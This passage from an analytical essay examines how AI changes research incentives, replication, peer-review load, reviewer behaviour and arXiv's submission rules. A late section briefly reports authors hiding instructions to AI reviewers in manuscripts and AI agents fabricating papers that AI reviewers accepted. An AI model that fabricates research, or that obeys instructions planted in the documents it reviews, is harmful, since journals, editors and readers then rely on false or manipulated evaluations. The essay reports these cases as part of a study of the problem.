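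An able assistant loses because her good review no longer sets her apart and because the number of doctoral places stays the same however productive everyone becomes. If 200 applicants with strong letters compete for 100 places, each has a 50% chance. If AI helps professors and assistants produce enough good work to justify strong letters for 400 applicants, each applicant's chance falls to 25%. Competition for permanent posts works the same way several years later.

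In the model, professors who care about their reputation respond by basing their letters on novel tasks alone. That would help assistants whose professors let them work on ideas and hurt those who spend two years cleaning data. It may also favour students from elite universities, who have had more practice presenting their own ideas. But AI could act as a private tutor for students who never had a good course in statistics or programming, so the overall effect on inequality is unclear.

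The weakest assumption is that AI cannot do the novel tasks without a capable person. AI systems have already solved research problems in the First Proof project, so professors may soon learn as little about a research assistant from a clever written hypothesis as they do from a tidy dataset. They would then have to learn about her from conversation, much as departments do in Pal and Park's hiring model. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* contains no data, but it suggests a testable prediction that recommendation letters should increasingly praise applicants' ideas rather than their coding.

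Tenure candidates could face similar pressure. Jiang (2025), in *Tenure Under Pressure*, simulated business schools whose journals can accept only a fixed number of papers. The first people to use AI gained, but acceptance rates then fell and tenure-track faculty suffered most. Jiang worries that committees will compare them with colleagues who earned tenure when publishing was easier.

### Whether AI can make checking cheap

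Everett and Earp's argument depends on replication being burdensome for whoever does it. Suppose that a researcher loses 3 points by running a check, which brings each of the ten people in her field, herself included, 0.5 points. The field gains 5 points in total, but she loses 3 to gain 0.5, so she leaves the check to someone else. If an AI agent reduces her loss to 0.4 points, she gains 0.1 points overall by running the check herself, so she no longer needs a conscience, a prize or a rule to motivate her.

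Several recent trials tested whether agents can do this kind of work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (June 2026) gave two agents, Claude Code and Codex, 221 tasks from four disciplines. Both reproduced a large share of the published findings from the original data and code, and Claude Code did substantially better. The researchers picked studies that were either fully reproducible or impossible to reproduce because data were missing. This is a good way to test the agents, but the success rates therefore do not measure how much of the literature is reproducible.

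*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) describes a harder test, in which agents had the paper and the data but not the original code. They still recovered many of the results. Some failures may be due to gaps in the papers, since an agent has to guess at any step the researchers didn't explain, such as how they handled missing answers. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) tested agents on 112 social science papers for which people had already published a reproduction report. The agent had to decide for itself whether the data and code supported each paper's main findings, which is closer to what an editor would want to know.

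All three trials concern reproduction, the narrower check that uses a study's original data. Everett and Earp wanted psychologists to repeat studies with new participants, which catches different problems.

| Problem in the paper | Rerunning the original code | Writing new code from the paper | Repeating the study with new participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number copied wrongly from the results | Yes | Yes | Only if the error is large |
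| A mistake in the code | Usually not, because it happens again | Often | Only if it changed the result a lot |
| The best of 20 analyses, reported alone | No | No | Usually |
| Invented data | No | No | Usually |

Agents could do more about the third problem than the table suggests. If the authors share their data, an agent can run the other 19 analyses and show how much the result depends on the choices they made. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* mentions such checks as a next step. They would make it harder to pass off a lucky analysis as a planned one.

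Agents cannot make participants or lab work much cheaper, though. A psychologist still has to recruit and pay 200 people, and a biologist still has to grow the cells. In machine learning, an agent can repeat an entire study for the cost of computing. AI therefore weakens the original dilemma most in computational fields and least in the kind of experimental psychology that Everett and Earp wrote about.

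AI can also read papers to look for errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker, based on OpenAI's GPT-5, that looked for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues. Experts examined 316 of the problems it flagged in published papers and judged 83.2% of them to be real mistakes. That is accurate enough to be useful, but a real mistake can be trivial, and the figure doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed.

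*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models find errors in papers. Its 713 test cases each contain an error, inserted by a language model, that undermines a paper's main claims. When allowed to name ten suspicious passages per paper, GPT-5, the best model tested, included the right one 39.1% of the time. An editor who checked all ten passages in every case would read 7,130 passages to find about 279 of the errors, and would still miss the other 434. Newer models are probably better at this, and inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than those authors make.

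Some models are much worse at checking papers. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether articles in eight journals contained clear errors. Google's Gemma 3 flagged almost every article, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS flagged over 90% of the articles in six of the journals. Many of those articles may contain errors, but a checker that flags nearly everything gives an editor little help in deciding which papers to read first.

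Even with a good checker, people still have to confirm each error, contact the authors and persuade the journal to publish a correction, all for little credit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, reviewed 230 publications and institutional records and concluded that trustworthy evaluation is now the main bottleneck. Models can quickly produce papers and reviews of them, but it still takes a lot of work to establish that the evidence is sound and to make a decision that someone will be accountable for.

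### Correct proofs and important ones

Checking can become far easier in mathematics than in most fields. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes a proof in a formal language, and the software accepts it only if every step follows from the previous ones. A reader then only has to check that the formal statement means what the author says it means, without having to trust the author or the AI that found the proof. A mistake in the proof itself would rarely mislead anyone.

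However, the software cannot show whether a theorem was worth proving. An AI system could generate 1,000 new theorems about sums of whole numbers, all correct but nearly all uninteresting. If a doctoral student spent ten minutes checking whether each one helped with her thesis, she would need about 167 hours. Like any sound but trivial paper, these theorems would take up her time even though no one had taken a shortcut.

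Nee and colleagues make a similar distinction when they say that a paper's "knowledge value" depends on whether its result is correct and novel, whether other people can reuse it, and whether it explains anything. Mathematicians can settle correctness in minutes with a formal proof. They may need years to judge the rest, because a result often turns out to matter only when someone uses it for something else. An AI system could still give a useful opinion on importance, as an experienced colleague might, but no equivalent of the proof checker Lean exists to show that the opinion is right.

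The harm that one shortcut does to each colleague, h in the ten-researcher game, therefore has two parts. One comes from errors that mislead people, and better checking can reduce it. The other comes from the time people spend on papers that were not worth reading. Better checking does little to reduce this second part, and making papers easier to write probably increases it.

### The ten-researcher game with AI

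In the original game, a shortcut gave its author 3 points and took 0.5 points from each of the ten researchers. Suppose AI raises the gain, g, to 4 points because an author who skips the checks can now publish even more. The effect on the group depends on how h, the loss to each researcher, changes. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured g or h in a real field.

| Harm to each researcher per shortcut (h) | One researcher's net gain from a shortcut | Points each if all take shortcuts | Points each if all work carefully |
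|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as before | 3.5 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.8, if AI makes errors harder to spot | 3.2 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.3, if better checking catches many errors | 3.7 | 11 | 10 |

With h at 0.5, all ten researchers end with 10 + 4 − 5 = 9 points. That is less than the 10 points from careful work, but more than the 8 they got when g was 3, because each shortcut now brings more benefit for the same harm. However, h could rise if convincing AI-written papers mislead more readers, or if so many papers appear that people miss the good ones. If it rises to 0.8, the researchers end with 6 points.

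If h falls to 0.3, researchers end at 11 and the social dilemma disappears. They still take shortcuts, but they are better off than if everyone had worked carefully, because software catches enough of the errors with little effort from anyone. The author's own check now takes more effort than it is worth. When g is 4, the dilemma disappears once h drops below 0.4.

This hopeful result depends on the 4 points being a real benefit, such as useful findings or free time. If they are taken from rivals, as in the contest for a fixed number of posts, the ten researchers end at 5, 2 and 7 points in the three cases, all below 10. If half of the gain is real and half is taken from rivals, they end at 9 points even with h at 0.3. AI has made papers easier to produce but has not created more permanent posts, so much of what an early-career researcher gains from extra papers is probably something another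 researcher loses.

Faster checking could help more if authors used it before they published. If a thorough check took an afternoon instead of ten weeks, skipping it would save very little time. If g fell to 0.2 while h was 0.3, a shortcut would leave its author 0.1 points worse off overall, so she would work carefully whatever the others did, even in a contest for a fixed number of jobs.

A check can also lose her the paper. Suppose that it takes no time or money, that it has a one-in-four chance of showing that her result is wrong, and that the paper is worth 4 points to her career. On average, she loses 1 point by running the check and gains only 0.3 points by keeping a possible error out of the record, so she is better off not running it. This changes if she expects the journal or her readers to run the same check, because a wrong result would then lose her the paper anyway, and probably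 some of her reputation too.

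## How rising submissions can weaken peer review

A journal can run such checks only if someone has time for them. Reviewers were already hard to find before generative AI, and journals now receive many more manuscripts. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cites figures from two of the largest publishers. Elsevier received more than 4.2 million submissions in 2025, up about 20% from the year before, and Springer Nature received 3.1 million, up more than 30%. By comparison, the number of scientific publications grew by about 4% to 6% a year over much of the twentieth century.

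These totals count submissions rather than papers, so a paper that two journals reject and a third accepts can count three times. But growth seems to be speeding up. Dahl (2026), in *Is Growth Always Good News?*, reports that journals using the submission system ScholarOne received 33% more manuscripts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before, for a two-year increase of about 56%. Dahl runs ScholarOne for Silverchair, which processed 3.86 million submissions in 2025, so the increase affects many journals.

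### Why reviewers turn down more invitations

Editors using ScholarOne also have to ask more people before someone agrees to review. According to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024.

Researchers probably agreed to at least as many reviews in 2024 as in 2018, because the acceptance rate roughly halved while the number of invitations more than doubled. If invitations had exactly doubled, every 100 sent in 2018 would have brought 43 acceptances, and the corresponding 200 in 2024 would have brought 44. But the pool of reviewers grew by 54% over roughly the same period, so the average person in it may have accepted about a third fewer.

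The refusals delay review even when an editor eventually finds someone. For every 100 invitations, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who say no or never answer, according to Silverchair's *Everyone in scholarly publishing has heard the warning*. Part of the problem is that the methods editors use most to find reviewers have the lowest acceptance rates. Asking someone they already have a relationship with works best.

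Achim cites a study of six journals in ecology and evolution, where the share of review invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. AI can't have started this decline, and the extra manuscripts of the past few years have arrived in a system that was already under strain.

### Submissions and reviews at one journal

In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) look more closely at the extra manuscripts. As editors at the management journal *Organization Science*, they had access to all 6,957 first submissions it received between January 2021 and February 2026. The journal received 42% more submissions in 2024 and 2025 than in 2022 and 2023 (excluding December 2023 and December 2025). They used Pangram, a commercial detector, to estimate how much of each abstract AI had written.

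Submissions with little or no AI writing fell, but AI-assisted submissions rose by more. Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI accounts for nearly all of the growth. That is plausible, but the shift alone doesn't prove it, because authors may have started using AI to write papers they would have submitted anyway.

The table shows what editors did with the submissions that arrived after ChatGPT's release.

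| Estimated AI writing in the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15% to 30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30% to 70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light use of AI made no detectable difference to a paper's chances, but papers with a lot of AI writing did much worse. Editors probably did not know which papers these were, so they seem to have judged them weaker. But AI may not have made them weaker, because Gartenberg and colleagues found no significant link between AI writing and the editors' decisions when they compared papers by the same authors. Authors with weak papers may simply use AI more.

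Editors kept most of the heavily AI-written papers from reaching reviewers, but they still had to read them. The journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. Some deputy editors now handle over 250 manuscripts a year. Recruiting more editors kept the load on each reviewer roughly stable, so at this journal the harm fell mainly on editors, who are also volunteers. A journal that can't recruit this many editors would have to pass more work to reviewers or reject papers after a quicker look.

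Gartenberg and colleagues also tested whether publication pressure contributes to the rise in submissions. Many business schools reward papers in 24 journals on a list that the University of Texas at Dallas introduced in 2005. They identified 48 schools that published much more in these journals once the list existed, and matched them with 48 schools that had published similar amounts before 2005 but increased their output less. After ChatGPT's release, submissions rose more from the first group than from the second, by about one extra paper per school every ten months. All of this difference came from papers with signs of AI writing.

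This is some of the best evidence so far that career incentives affect how researchers use AI. It is indirect, because Gartenberg and colleagues inferred the incentives from publication patterns rather than observing the schools' promotion rules. When schools in mainland China and Hong Kong are excluded, the difference shrinks to one paper every 15 months and becomes less certain.

### Reviews written with AI

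Reviewers can save time with AI too. Silverchair found that 53% of reviewers use it for some part of the task, mostly without guidance from publishers. At *Organization Science*, over 30% of recent reviews show signs of AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, adjusting for each reviewer's usual habits, and found that reviews with more AI writing used more words about theory and fewer about data. Word counts are a crude measure of a review's quality, but a reviewer who neglects the data is less likely to catch an unchecked analysis.

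These reviews had no detectable effect on whether editors rejected a paper. Gartenberg and colleagues suspect that editors ignore them and rely on their own judgment or on the other reviewers. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a ten-percentage-point difference in rejection rates between papers with entirely AI-written reviews and papers with none.

Machine-learning conferences have a larger problem of scale. Liu and colleagues note that ICLR had 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, and that its 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each, in one season. They also cite an estimate by Liang and colleagues that language models had substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews written for several conferences soon after ChatGPT's release. That share includes text from reviewers who used AI to tidy up their own assessments and from reviewers who had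 it assess the papers.

A study by Sharma, Joachims and Dean of more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews suggests that it matters whether AI writes the whole review or a human reviewer uses it for help. Liu and colleagues report that fully AI-generated reviews gave scores that were closer together and distinguished less well between good and bad papers. Human reviewers who used AI were less lenient than the AI alone.

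Rules about AI seem to have limited influence on what reviewers do. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers at ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, to a strict or a permissive policy on AI. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the strict policy said they had used a language model. Of those under the permissive policy, 36.5% said they had used one in a way the policy didn't allow. Scores and decisions hardly differed between the two groups. However, the experiment varied the rules rather than reviewers' use of AI, so it does not show that AI reviews are harmless.

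### How inaccurate reviews attract more submissions

Bergstrom and Gross (2025), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, argue that poor reviewing can itself increase the number of submissions. In their model, a prestigious journal has room for a fixed share of a field's papers, and each author has a rough idea of how good her paper is. Acceptance brings her a benefit v. Submitting reduces her net benefit by c whatever the outcome, partly because a rejection delays publication elsewhere.

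An author submits a paper only if her chance of acceptance is at least c/v, where c is the cost of submitting and v is the value of acceptance. If acceptance is worth five times the cost of submitting, she needs a chance of at least 20%. When reviewers are accurate, an author with a weak paper knows she has little chance and sends it to a less selective journal. Authors therefore do some of the selection themselves before peer review begins.

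Suppose a field has 30 strong papers and 100 weak ones, and the journal has 24 places. With accurate reviewers, the editor would accept 80% of the strong papers and 10% of any weak ones submitted. No author of a weak paper submits, so all 24 places go to strong papers.

Now suppose reviewers become less accurate, so that an editor who accepts 20% of weak papers accepts only 60% of strong ones. Only 18 strong papers get in, which leaves six places. Weak papers then arrive until their chance of acceptance falls to 20%, which happens when there are 30 of them for the six places. Reviewers now have 60 papers to read instead of 30. If the extra work makes them even less accurate, fewer strong papers get in and more weak ones arrive.

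| Strong papers accepted | Weak papers submitted | Papers to review | Weak papers published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 60% | 30 | 60 | 6 |
| 50% | 45 | 75 | 9 |

In this example, the load grew without anyone writing an extra paper, because authors who used to hold back now submit in the hope of getting lucky. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, the cycle normally settles at a higher load before every author submits everything. But it amplifies other changes. If a paper in a top journal becomes worth ten times the cost of submitting, a 10% chance of acceptance is enough to make an author try, and the errors of overworked reviewers then encourage even more authors. The cycle can also prolong the effects of a temporary surge in submissions, because reviewing remains poor for a while after the extra papers have gone.

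Reviewers have more work when there are several prestigious journals, because an author whose paper is rejected can try the next one. If reviews are inaccurate, she also learns little from a rejection about the paper's quality. Bergstrom and Gross consider an extreme case in which authors know exactly how good their papers are and never run out of journals. Only the best papers are worth submitting, and all of them are eventually published. If the weakest of these has a 20% chance of acceptance at each journal, it needs five submissions on average. With three reviewers per journal, that means an average of 15 reviews for a paper that was certain to be published eventually. Readers benefit from the perfect selection, but authors would have made the same selection without the actual rejections, as long as they still expected them.

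Editors can protect reviewers by rejecting more papers without review, as those at *Organization Science* did. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, this helps authors, readers and reviewers when there is only one prestigious journal. When journals share a pool of reviewers, an editor who sends out a doubtful paper gets all the benefit of the reviews, while every journal that needs those reviewers bears part of the burden. Bergstrom and Gross therefore expect editors to send out too many papers, for the same reason that Hardin's herdsmen keep too many cattle.

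The model was not designed to explain the effects of AI. It takes the number of papers and their quality as given, but AI changes both. Making papers easier to write would not necessarily lower c, because the author has already written her paper when she decides where to send it. The effect on readers is also less clear than in the example above. In the full model, less accurate reviewing always makes authors and reviewers worse off, but it can raise or lower the average quality of published papers.

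### When weak papers can imitate strong ones

Achim's model accounts for papers taking less effort to produce. The editor can't observe how good a researcher's work is, but she can observe its scope, meaning roughly how much the paper attempts. Because ambitious work is harder for weaker researchers to produce, she uses scope to decide how thoroughly reviewers should examine each paper.

An example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. Suppose an editor promises an especially thorough review to any paper with 20 additional analyses. Researchers value such a review because it can establish that their findings are sound. It is worth 5 points to a weak researcher, but the analyses would take her 6 points' worth of effort, so she doesn't do them. They would take a strong researcher only 2 points' worth.

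AI then cuts the effort to a tenth. The weak researcher can now get a benefit of 5 points for 0.6 points of effort, so she imitates the strong one. The editor could demand 200 analyses, which would again take the weak researcher 6 points of effort. But if reviewers need 15 minutes to examine each analysis, a review that used to take five hours would take 50. Achim proves that, as production takes less effort, maintaining this kind of barrier eventually requires more time than any fixed supply of reviewers can provide.

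The editor can also make imitation less attractive by having strong-looking papers reviewed less thoroughly and weak-looking ones more thoroughly. This wastes some of the reviewers' time, because they usually establish more in an hour spent on strong work. If even this starts to waste too much of their time, she has to treat the two kinds of paper alike.

Suppose an hour of reviewing establishes 4 units of knowledge when the paper is strong and 1 unit when it is weak. If reviewers give 100 hours and the editor can direct them all to strong papers, they establish 400 units. If she has to split their time equally between strong and weak papers, they establish 250. Reviewers in the model volunteer because they want to contribute to science, so they give less time when it achieves less. If they cut back to 80 hours, the total falls to 200 units, half of what it was before AI made papers easier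 to produce.

Achim calls this the "verification bottleneck". Once papers take little enough effort to produce, making them even easier to produce can no longer increase the knowledge that peer review establishes, and may reduce it, even though the editor uses her reviewers as well as possible. The decline can level off once she stops trying to tell papers apart. Society as a whole could still gain, because researchers spend less effort on each paper. The model also leaves out knowledge that reviewers haven't verified, such as a correct preprint that other researchers test and use.

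The result depends heavily on the assumptions that AI makes research easier to produce but not easier to review, and that the editor cannot see quality directly. If she can, the same progress in AI never reduces verified knowledge in the model. Achim also cites a warning by Atasu that AI-assisted submissions can overload reviewers through their number alone, even without imitation.

### How a field can tip into superficial reviewing

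In Achim's model, the editor always responds optimally, and reviewers choose only how much time to spend. In Liu and colleagues' model, reviewers choose how carefully to work, as authors in the coordination game described earlier chose between exploratory research and research aimed at getting accepted. With different parameter values, the same model can show how AI might push a field from one stable state to the other.

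Let x be the share of authors who do acceptance-oriented research, and y the share of reviews that are superficial. The following payoffs are illustrative and do not come from Liu and colleagues or from data:

- An author's gain from acceptance-oriented rather than exploratory research is −1 + 2.5y.
- A reviewer's gain from a superficial rather than a careful review is −1.5 + 2.5x.

If all reviews are careful, acceptance-oriented research leaves an author 1 point worse off. This disadvantage shrinks as superficial reviews spread, and becomes an advantage once they make up more than 40% of reviews (1 ÷ 2.5). Superficial reviewing becomes attractive once more than 60% of authors do acceptance-oriented research (1.5 ÷ 2.5), because reviewers then have so much to review.

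Suppose that at first, 30% of authors in a field do acceptance-oriented research and 25% of reviews are superficial. An author would lose 0.375 points by switching to acceptance-oriented research, and a reviewer would lose 0.75 points by switching to superficial reviews, so both practices become rarer until almost everyone is careful.

Suppose AI lets authors produce acceptance-oriented papers with less effort and saves reviewers more time by writing their reports, so that the −1 and the −1.5 both become −0.5. Both thresholds then fall to 20%. At the same starting point as before, an author now gains 0.125 points from acceptance-oriented research and a reviewer gains 0.25 points from a superficial review, so both practices spread until they take over.

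The outcome depends on whether AI affects both authors and reviewers. The table shows the outcome from the same starting point if both adapt equally fast.

| What AI changes | Superficial reviews needed before authors switch | Acceptance-oriented authors needed before reviewers switch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 60% | Careful |
| Authors' payoffs only | 20% | 60% | Careful |
| Reviewers' payoffs only | 40% | 20% | Careful |
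| Both | 20% | 20% | Superficial |

When AI affects only authors or only reviewers, the other group moves back towards careful work quickly enough to reverse the trend. But if only reviewers' payoffs change and reviewers adapt more than about twice as fast as authors, the field still ends up superficial.

Once a field has tipped, restoring the original payoffs would not tip it back. When all reviews are superficial, an author still gains 1.5 points from acceptance-oriented research. When all authors do such research, a reviewer still gains 1 point from a superficial review, so nobody has a reason to switch back alone. This is a reason to act before a field tips, although nobody knows how close any real field is to tipping.

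AI could also affect how many papers each author submits. Liu and colleagues tested a case in which acceptance-oriented authors produce two papers for each exploratory one. In their numbers, an acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.35 points under careful review and an exploratory one 0.45. Two acceptance-oriented papers are worth 0.7, so acceptance-oriented research earns more even if every reviewer is careful. The careful state is then no longer stable, and the situation looks more like the strict social dilemma that Everett and Earp described than a coordination game. Better reviewing would not fix this unless reviewers became much better at rejecting the extra papers.

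### Which parts of the cycle researchers have observed

All three models depend on a chain of cause and effect, and some links have stronger evidence than others. In their literature review, Wang and colleagues similarly find that the evidence is strongest for the growth in production, the use of AI in reviewing and attempts to manipulate AI reviewers. It is weaker for how people adapt to new rules and for long-term effects on research.

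| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI increases submissions | Fairly good, though the size of the effect is uncertain |
| More submissions make reviewers harder to recruit | Plausible, but refusals were rising long before ChatGPT |
| Busier reviewers check less carefully | Little direct evidence |
| Less accurate reviews attract weaker submissions | Mostly theoretical |
| Journals publish less reliable work as a result | No good measurement yet |

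The third link is probably the most important to test, because the cycles in Bergstrom and Gross's model and in Liu and colleagues' both depend on it. Bergstrom and Gross give a good reason to expect it: an editor who needs more reviewers has to ask less suitable people or ask the best ones to do more. But the ScholarOne figures do not show that reviewers have become less accurate, and a larger pool might include people with more time for each paper. In NISO's summary, Silverchair's report describes peer review as inefficient and under strain, "but working".

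A conference could test this link fairly easily. Liu and colleagues suggest varying reviewers' workloads independently of which papers they get. The organisers could randomly assign three papers to some reviewers and six to others, and include a few papers with known errors. If the reviewers with six papers found fewer of the errors, or more often left the reviewing to AI, that would support the models. If they did equally well, the cycle would be less of a worry, at least within that range of workloads.

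The last link is harder to test because testing it requires a measure of scientific value that does not rely on reviewers' opinions. At *Organization Science*, the great majority of published abstracts still show little or no AI writing. This suggests that the editors have kept out most heavily AI-written papers, but it is not evidence that published papers are as reliable as before.

### Whether AI help for reviewers could break the cycle

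More accurate reviews would reverse Bergstrom and Gross's cycle. If AI helped reviewers recognise weak papers, researchers would have less reason to submit them, and reviewers would have more time for the rest. Achim finds that better verification tools, or better information for editors before review, would increase both verified knowledge and the time reviewers are willing to give.

But AI could save time on either kind of review. In the illustrative game, a model that writes a plausible report in a minute makes superficial reviewing more attractive, which changed the −1.5 to −0.5. A tool that reruns the analysis and finds the line of code with the error makes careful reviewing easier. If it saved enough time to change the −1.5 to −3, reviewers would prefer careful reviews even if every author did acceptance-oriented research. Superficial reviews would then be so rare that authors would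 have nothing to gain from them.

A journal could also run careful AI checks itself instead of waiting for reviewers to adopt them. Liu and colleagues calculate how many papers would need an independent, careful assessment to keep authors from switching to acceptance-oriented research, even if every volunteer reviewer was superficial. With the original illustrative payoffs, more than 60% of papers would need one. After AI has made acceptance-oriented papers easier to produce, more than 80% would. Human experts could hardly supply that many extra assessments, but software might. The assessments would have to decide whether papers are accepted, since authors could otherwise safely ignore them.

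Current AI reviewers are probably not reliable enough for this role on their own. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents fabricated papers without running any experiments, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. Some reviewers pointed out possible integrity problems but still gave scores high enough for acceptance. Other studies found that AI reviewers pay less attention to novelty than human experts. If journals relied on them heavily, the unusual ideas that exploratory research needs might be harder to publish.

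The material available for review may matter as much as the model's capability. In a study by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, an auditor looked for hidden flaws in papers by AI research systems, such as reporting only the most favourable benchmark. About half the papers were flawed, so the auditor did hardly better than guessing when it was right 53.7% of the time with the manuscript alone. Its accuracy rose to 81.5% when it also had records of how the system had produced the paper. AI help for reviewers may therefore achieve little unless authors also have to submit their code and a record of the analyses they tried.

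Authors will also adapt their papers to AI reviewers. Wang and colleagues report that researchers have found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in public manuscripts, and that authors can use repeated AI feedback to raise a paper's score without improving its evidence. An author who can run the journal's AI reviewer herself can keep rewording her paper until it passes. She will learn to write more confidently if the tool mostly rewards confident framing. But if it reruns her code and finds an error, the easiest way to pass is to fix the error, and she will have done the check the journal wanted.

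## Rules that could change the incentives

An author who expects the journal to rerun her code has a selfish reason to check it first. In a 1983 review, the psychologists David Messick and Marilynn Brewer divided solutions to social dilemmas into structural and motivational ones. Structural solutions, such as a compulsory code check by the journal, constrain what individuals do through organised group action, often with a regulator or some socially approved coercion. Motivational solutions rely on people's own preferences and social motives, as when an editor only urges authors to check their code. Everett and Earp use this division and expect more from structural solutions because they think most psychologists already care about the science.

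The ten-researcher game gives a rough idea of how strong a rule has to be. A researcher who takes a shortcut gains g = 3 points and loses h = 0.5 as her share of the harm. She therefore does better with careful work only if the expected penalty for a shortcut is more than g − h, or 2.5 points. If AI raises g to 4, the expected penalty has to exceed 3.5 points. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the loss that follows. If the most she can lose is the 10 points she started with, the chance of getting caught would have to be more than 25% when g = 3 and more than 35% when g = 4.

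A reward for careful work or a rule that lowers g would have the same effect as a penalty. Conscience also reduces the penalty needed. If careful work gives a researcher satisfaction worth 1 point, an expected penalty of just over 1.5 points is enough to keep her careful, or just over 2.5 with AI.

arXiv introduced a penalty of this kind in May 2026. 404 Media reported that authors who submit obviously AI-generated work face a one-year ban. In some cases they must afterwards submit work that has already passed peer review, typically three times, before arXiv treats them normally again, according to CERN Courier. A year is half of many postdoc contracts, so the loss is serious. But moderators can spot an invented reference much more easily than a result that the author picked from 50 analyses. The expected penalty may be high for the first shortcut and close to zero for the second. arXiv also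 typically holds all co-authors responsible for a paper, which gives a professor a reason to check a student's references but could cost the student a year for the professor's mistake.

### A replication in every doctorate

Everett and Earp built their proposal on an earlier one by Michael Frank and Rebecca Saxe, who wanted students in laboratory classes to replicate recent findings. Everett and Earp worried that undergraduates might lack the skills and that a single term might be too short. They also thought that if teaching replication was optional, professors who opted out would have more time for their own projects, which would bring back the dilemma.

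The proposal would instead require every psychology doctoral student at an accredited American institution, and perhaps in other countries, to replicate a major finding in her own area of research. She would write up the replication whatever the result and make a good-faith effort to publish it. She would not need a significant result or an acceptance letter, so she would gain nothing by trying analyses until one worked. In this respect the proposal is better designed than requiring students to publish a certain number of papers.

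The rule has to apply to everyone because much of what a student loses by replicating is her position relative to her rivals. Suppose a replication takes work worth 1 point and loses her 2 more points in the competition for posts, which her nine rivals split among themselves. It also gives each of the ten students 0.5 points of more reliable knowledge. If she is the only one to replicate, she ends up 2.5 points worse off. If all ten do it, their gains and losses in the competition cancel out. Each student loses 1 point to the work and gains 5 points from the ten replications, so each ends up 4 points better off.

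Everett and Earp admit that getting every accredited programme to adopt the rule at once is "by no means straightforward". As a fallback, they suggest that prestigious programmes start, since a famous affiliation would make up for some of the lost research time. A student at a little-known university would not have that protection if her department went first. Even a rule for the whole United States would not cover everyone in the job market, because American graduates compete for postdocs with people who trained elsewhere.

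A replication may also take much more work than one point suggests. Suppose the original study reported a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. A replication needs about 64 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. But replications in psychology have often found effects about half as large as first reported, and detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation takes about 250 people per group, or 500 in total, which few doctoral students can recruit and pay for a side project.

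A student who can't afford this might pick a finding that can be tested with only a short online questionnaire, or run the study badly. A careless replication would count as much toward the degree as a careful one, unless examiners approved the choice of study and the sample size in advance. Some students would also have to decide whether to test a finding by their own adviser, or by someone who might later hire them.

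Everett and Earp say that requiring doctoral students to complete a replication would lift the burden from early-career researchers, by which they mean people who already have a doctorate. The requirement would move the work to students, who have even less security. This could still be an improvement, because a student's funding usually lasts longer than a postdoc's contract and every student would face the same demand. But if the replication added six months to the doctorate, someone would have to pay for the extra time.

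Universities have since adopted weaker versions. Korbmacher and colleagues describe the Collaborative Replications and Education Project, in which undergraduates choose from the most cited recent studies in leading journals. Advisers rate whether a study is feasible, and groups of students and supervisors run it. Their data are then used in a meta-analysis, and the students are invited to be co-authors. Working in a consortium addresses some of Everett and Earp's doubts about undergraduates, because no single class has to collect a large sample in one term. In another model, graduate students do replications as part of their dissertations, and early-career researchers prepare the results for publication.

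These programmes produce replications that psychologists would otherwise lack, and they offer students authorship in return for their work. But instructors and departments join voluntarily, so the programmes don't remove the disadvantage to a doctoral student who replicates a study while rivals spend the same months on original work.

### arXiv's limit of two submissions a month

Whereas a replication requirement adds checks, arXiv has tried to limit how many papers need checking. Since 1 October 2026, nobody may submit more than two papers in a calendar month or have more than three active submissions at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Before AI, few people could write papers quickly enough to strain the volunteer moderators, and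 the moderators limited those people individually.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, defended the cap in a statement that Gault (2026) quotes. He said a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and use a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, so other authors' papers can wait for days or weeks.

| Month | Submissions to arXiv | Average per day |
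|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | 329 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 686 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 1,345 |
| October 2026, the first month with the cap | 42,152 | 1,360 |

The October figure, from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), was a record, but one month cannot show whether the cap failed. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. Submissions had grown by an average of 2.8% a month over the previous two years, and at that rate October would have had about 41,500. The actual number was 1.5% higher, a difference that ordinary seasonal change could easily explain. October also has one more day than September, and the daily average rose by only 1%.

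The total number of submissions is a poor measure of the cap's effect. Suppose 1,000 people submit one paper each and 50 people submit ten each, for a total of 1,500. A limit of two papers per person cuts the total to 1,100. If 500 newcomers then submit one paper each, the total rises to 1,600, even though the cap has kept out 400 papers. This is realistic because Data & Society, a research institute, reports that the surge comes mainly from new submitters. That seems to conflict with Dietterich's explanation unless many of the newcomers are also prolific.

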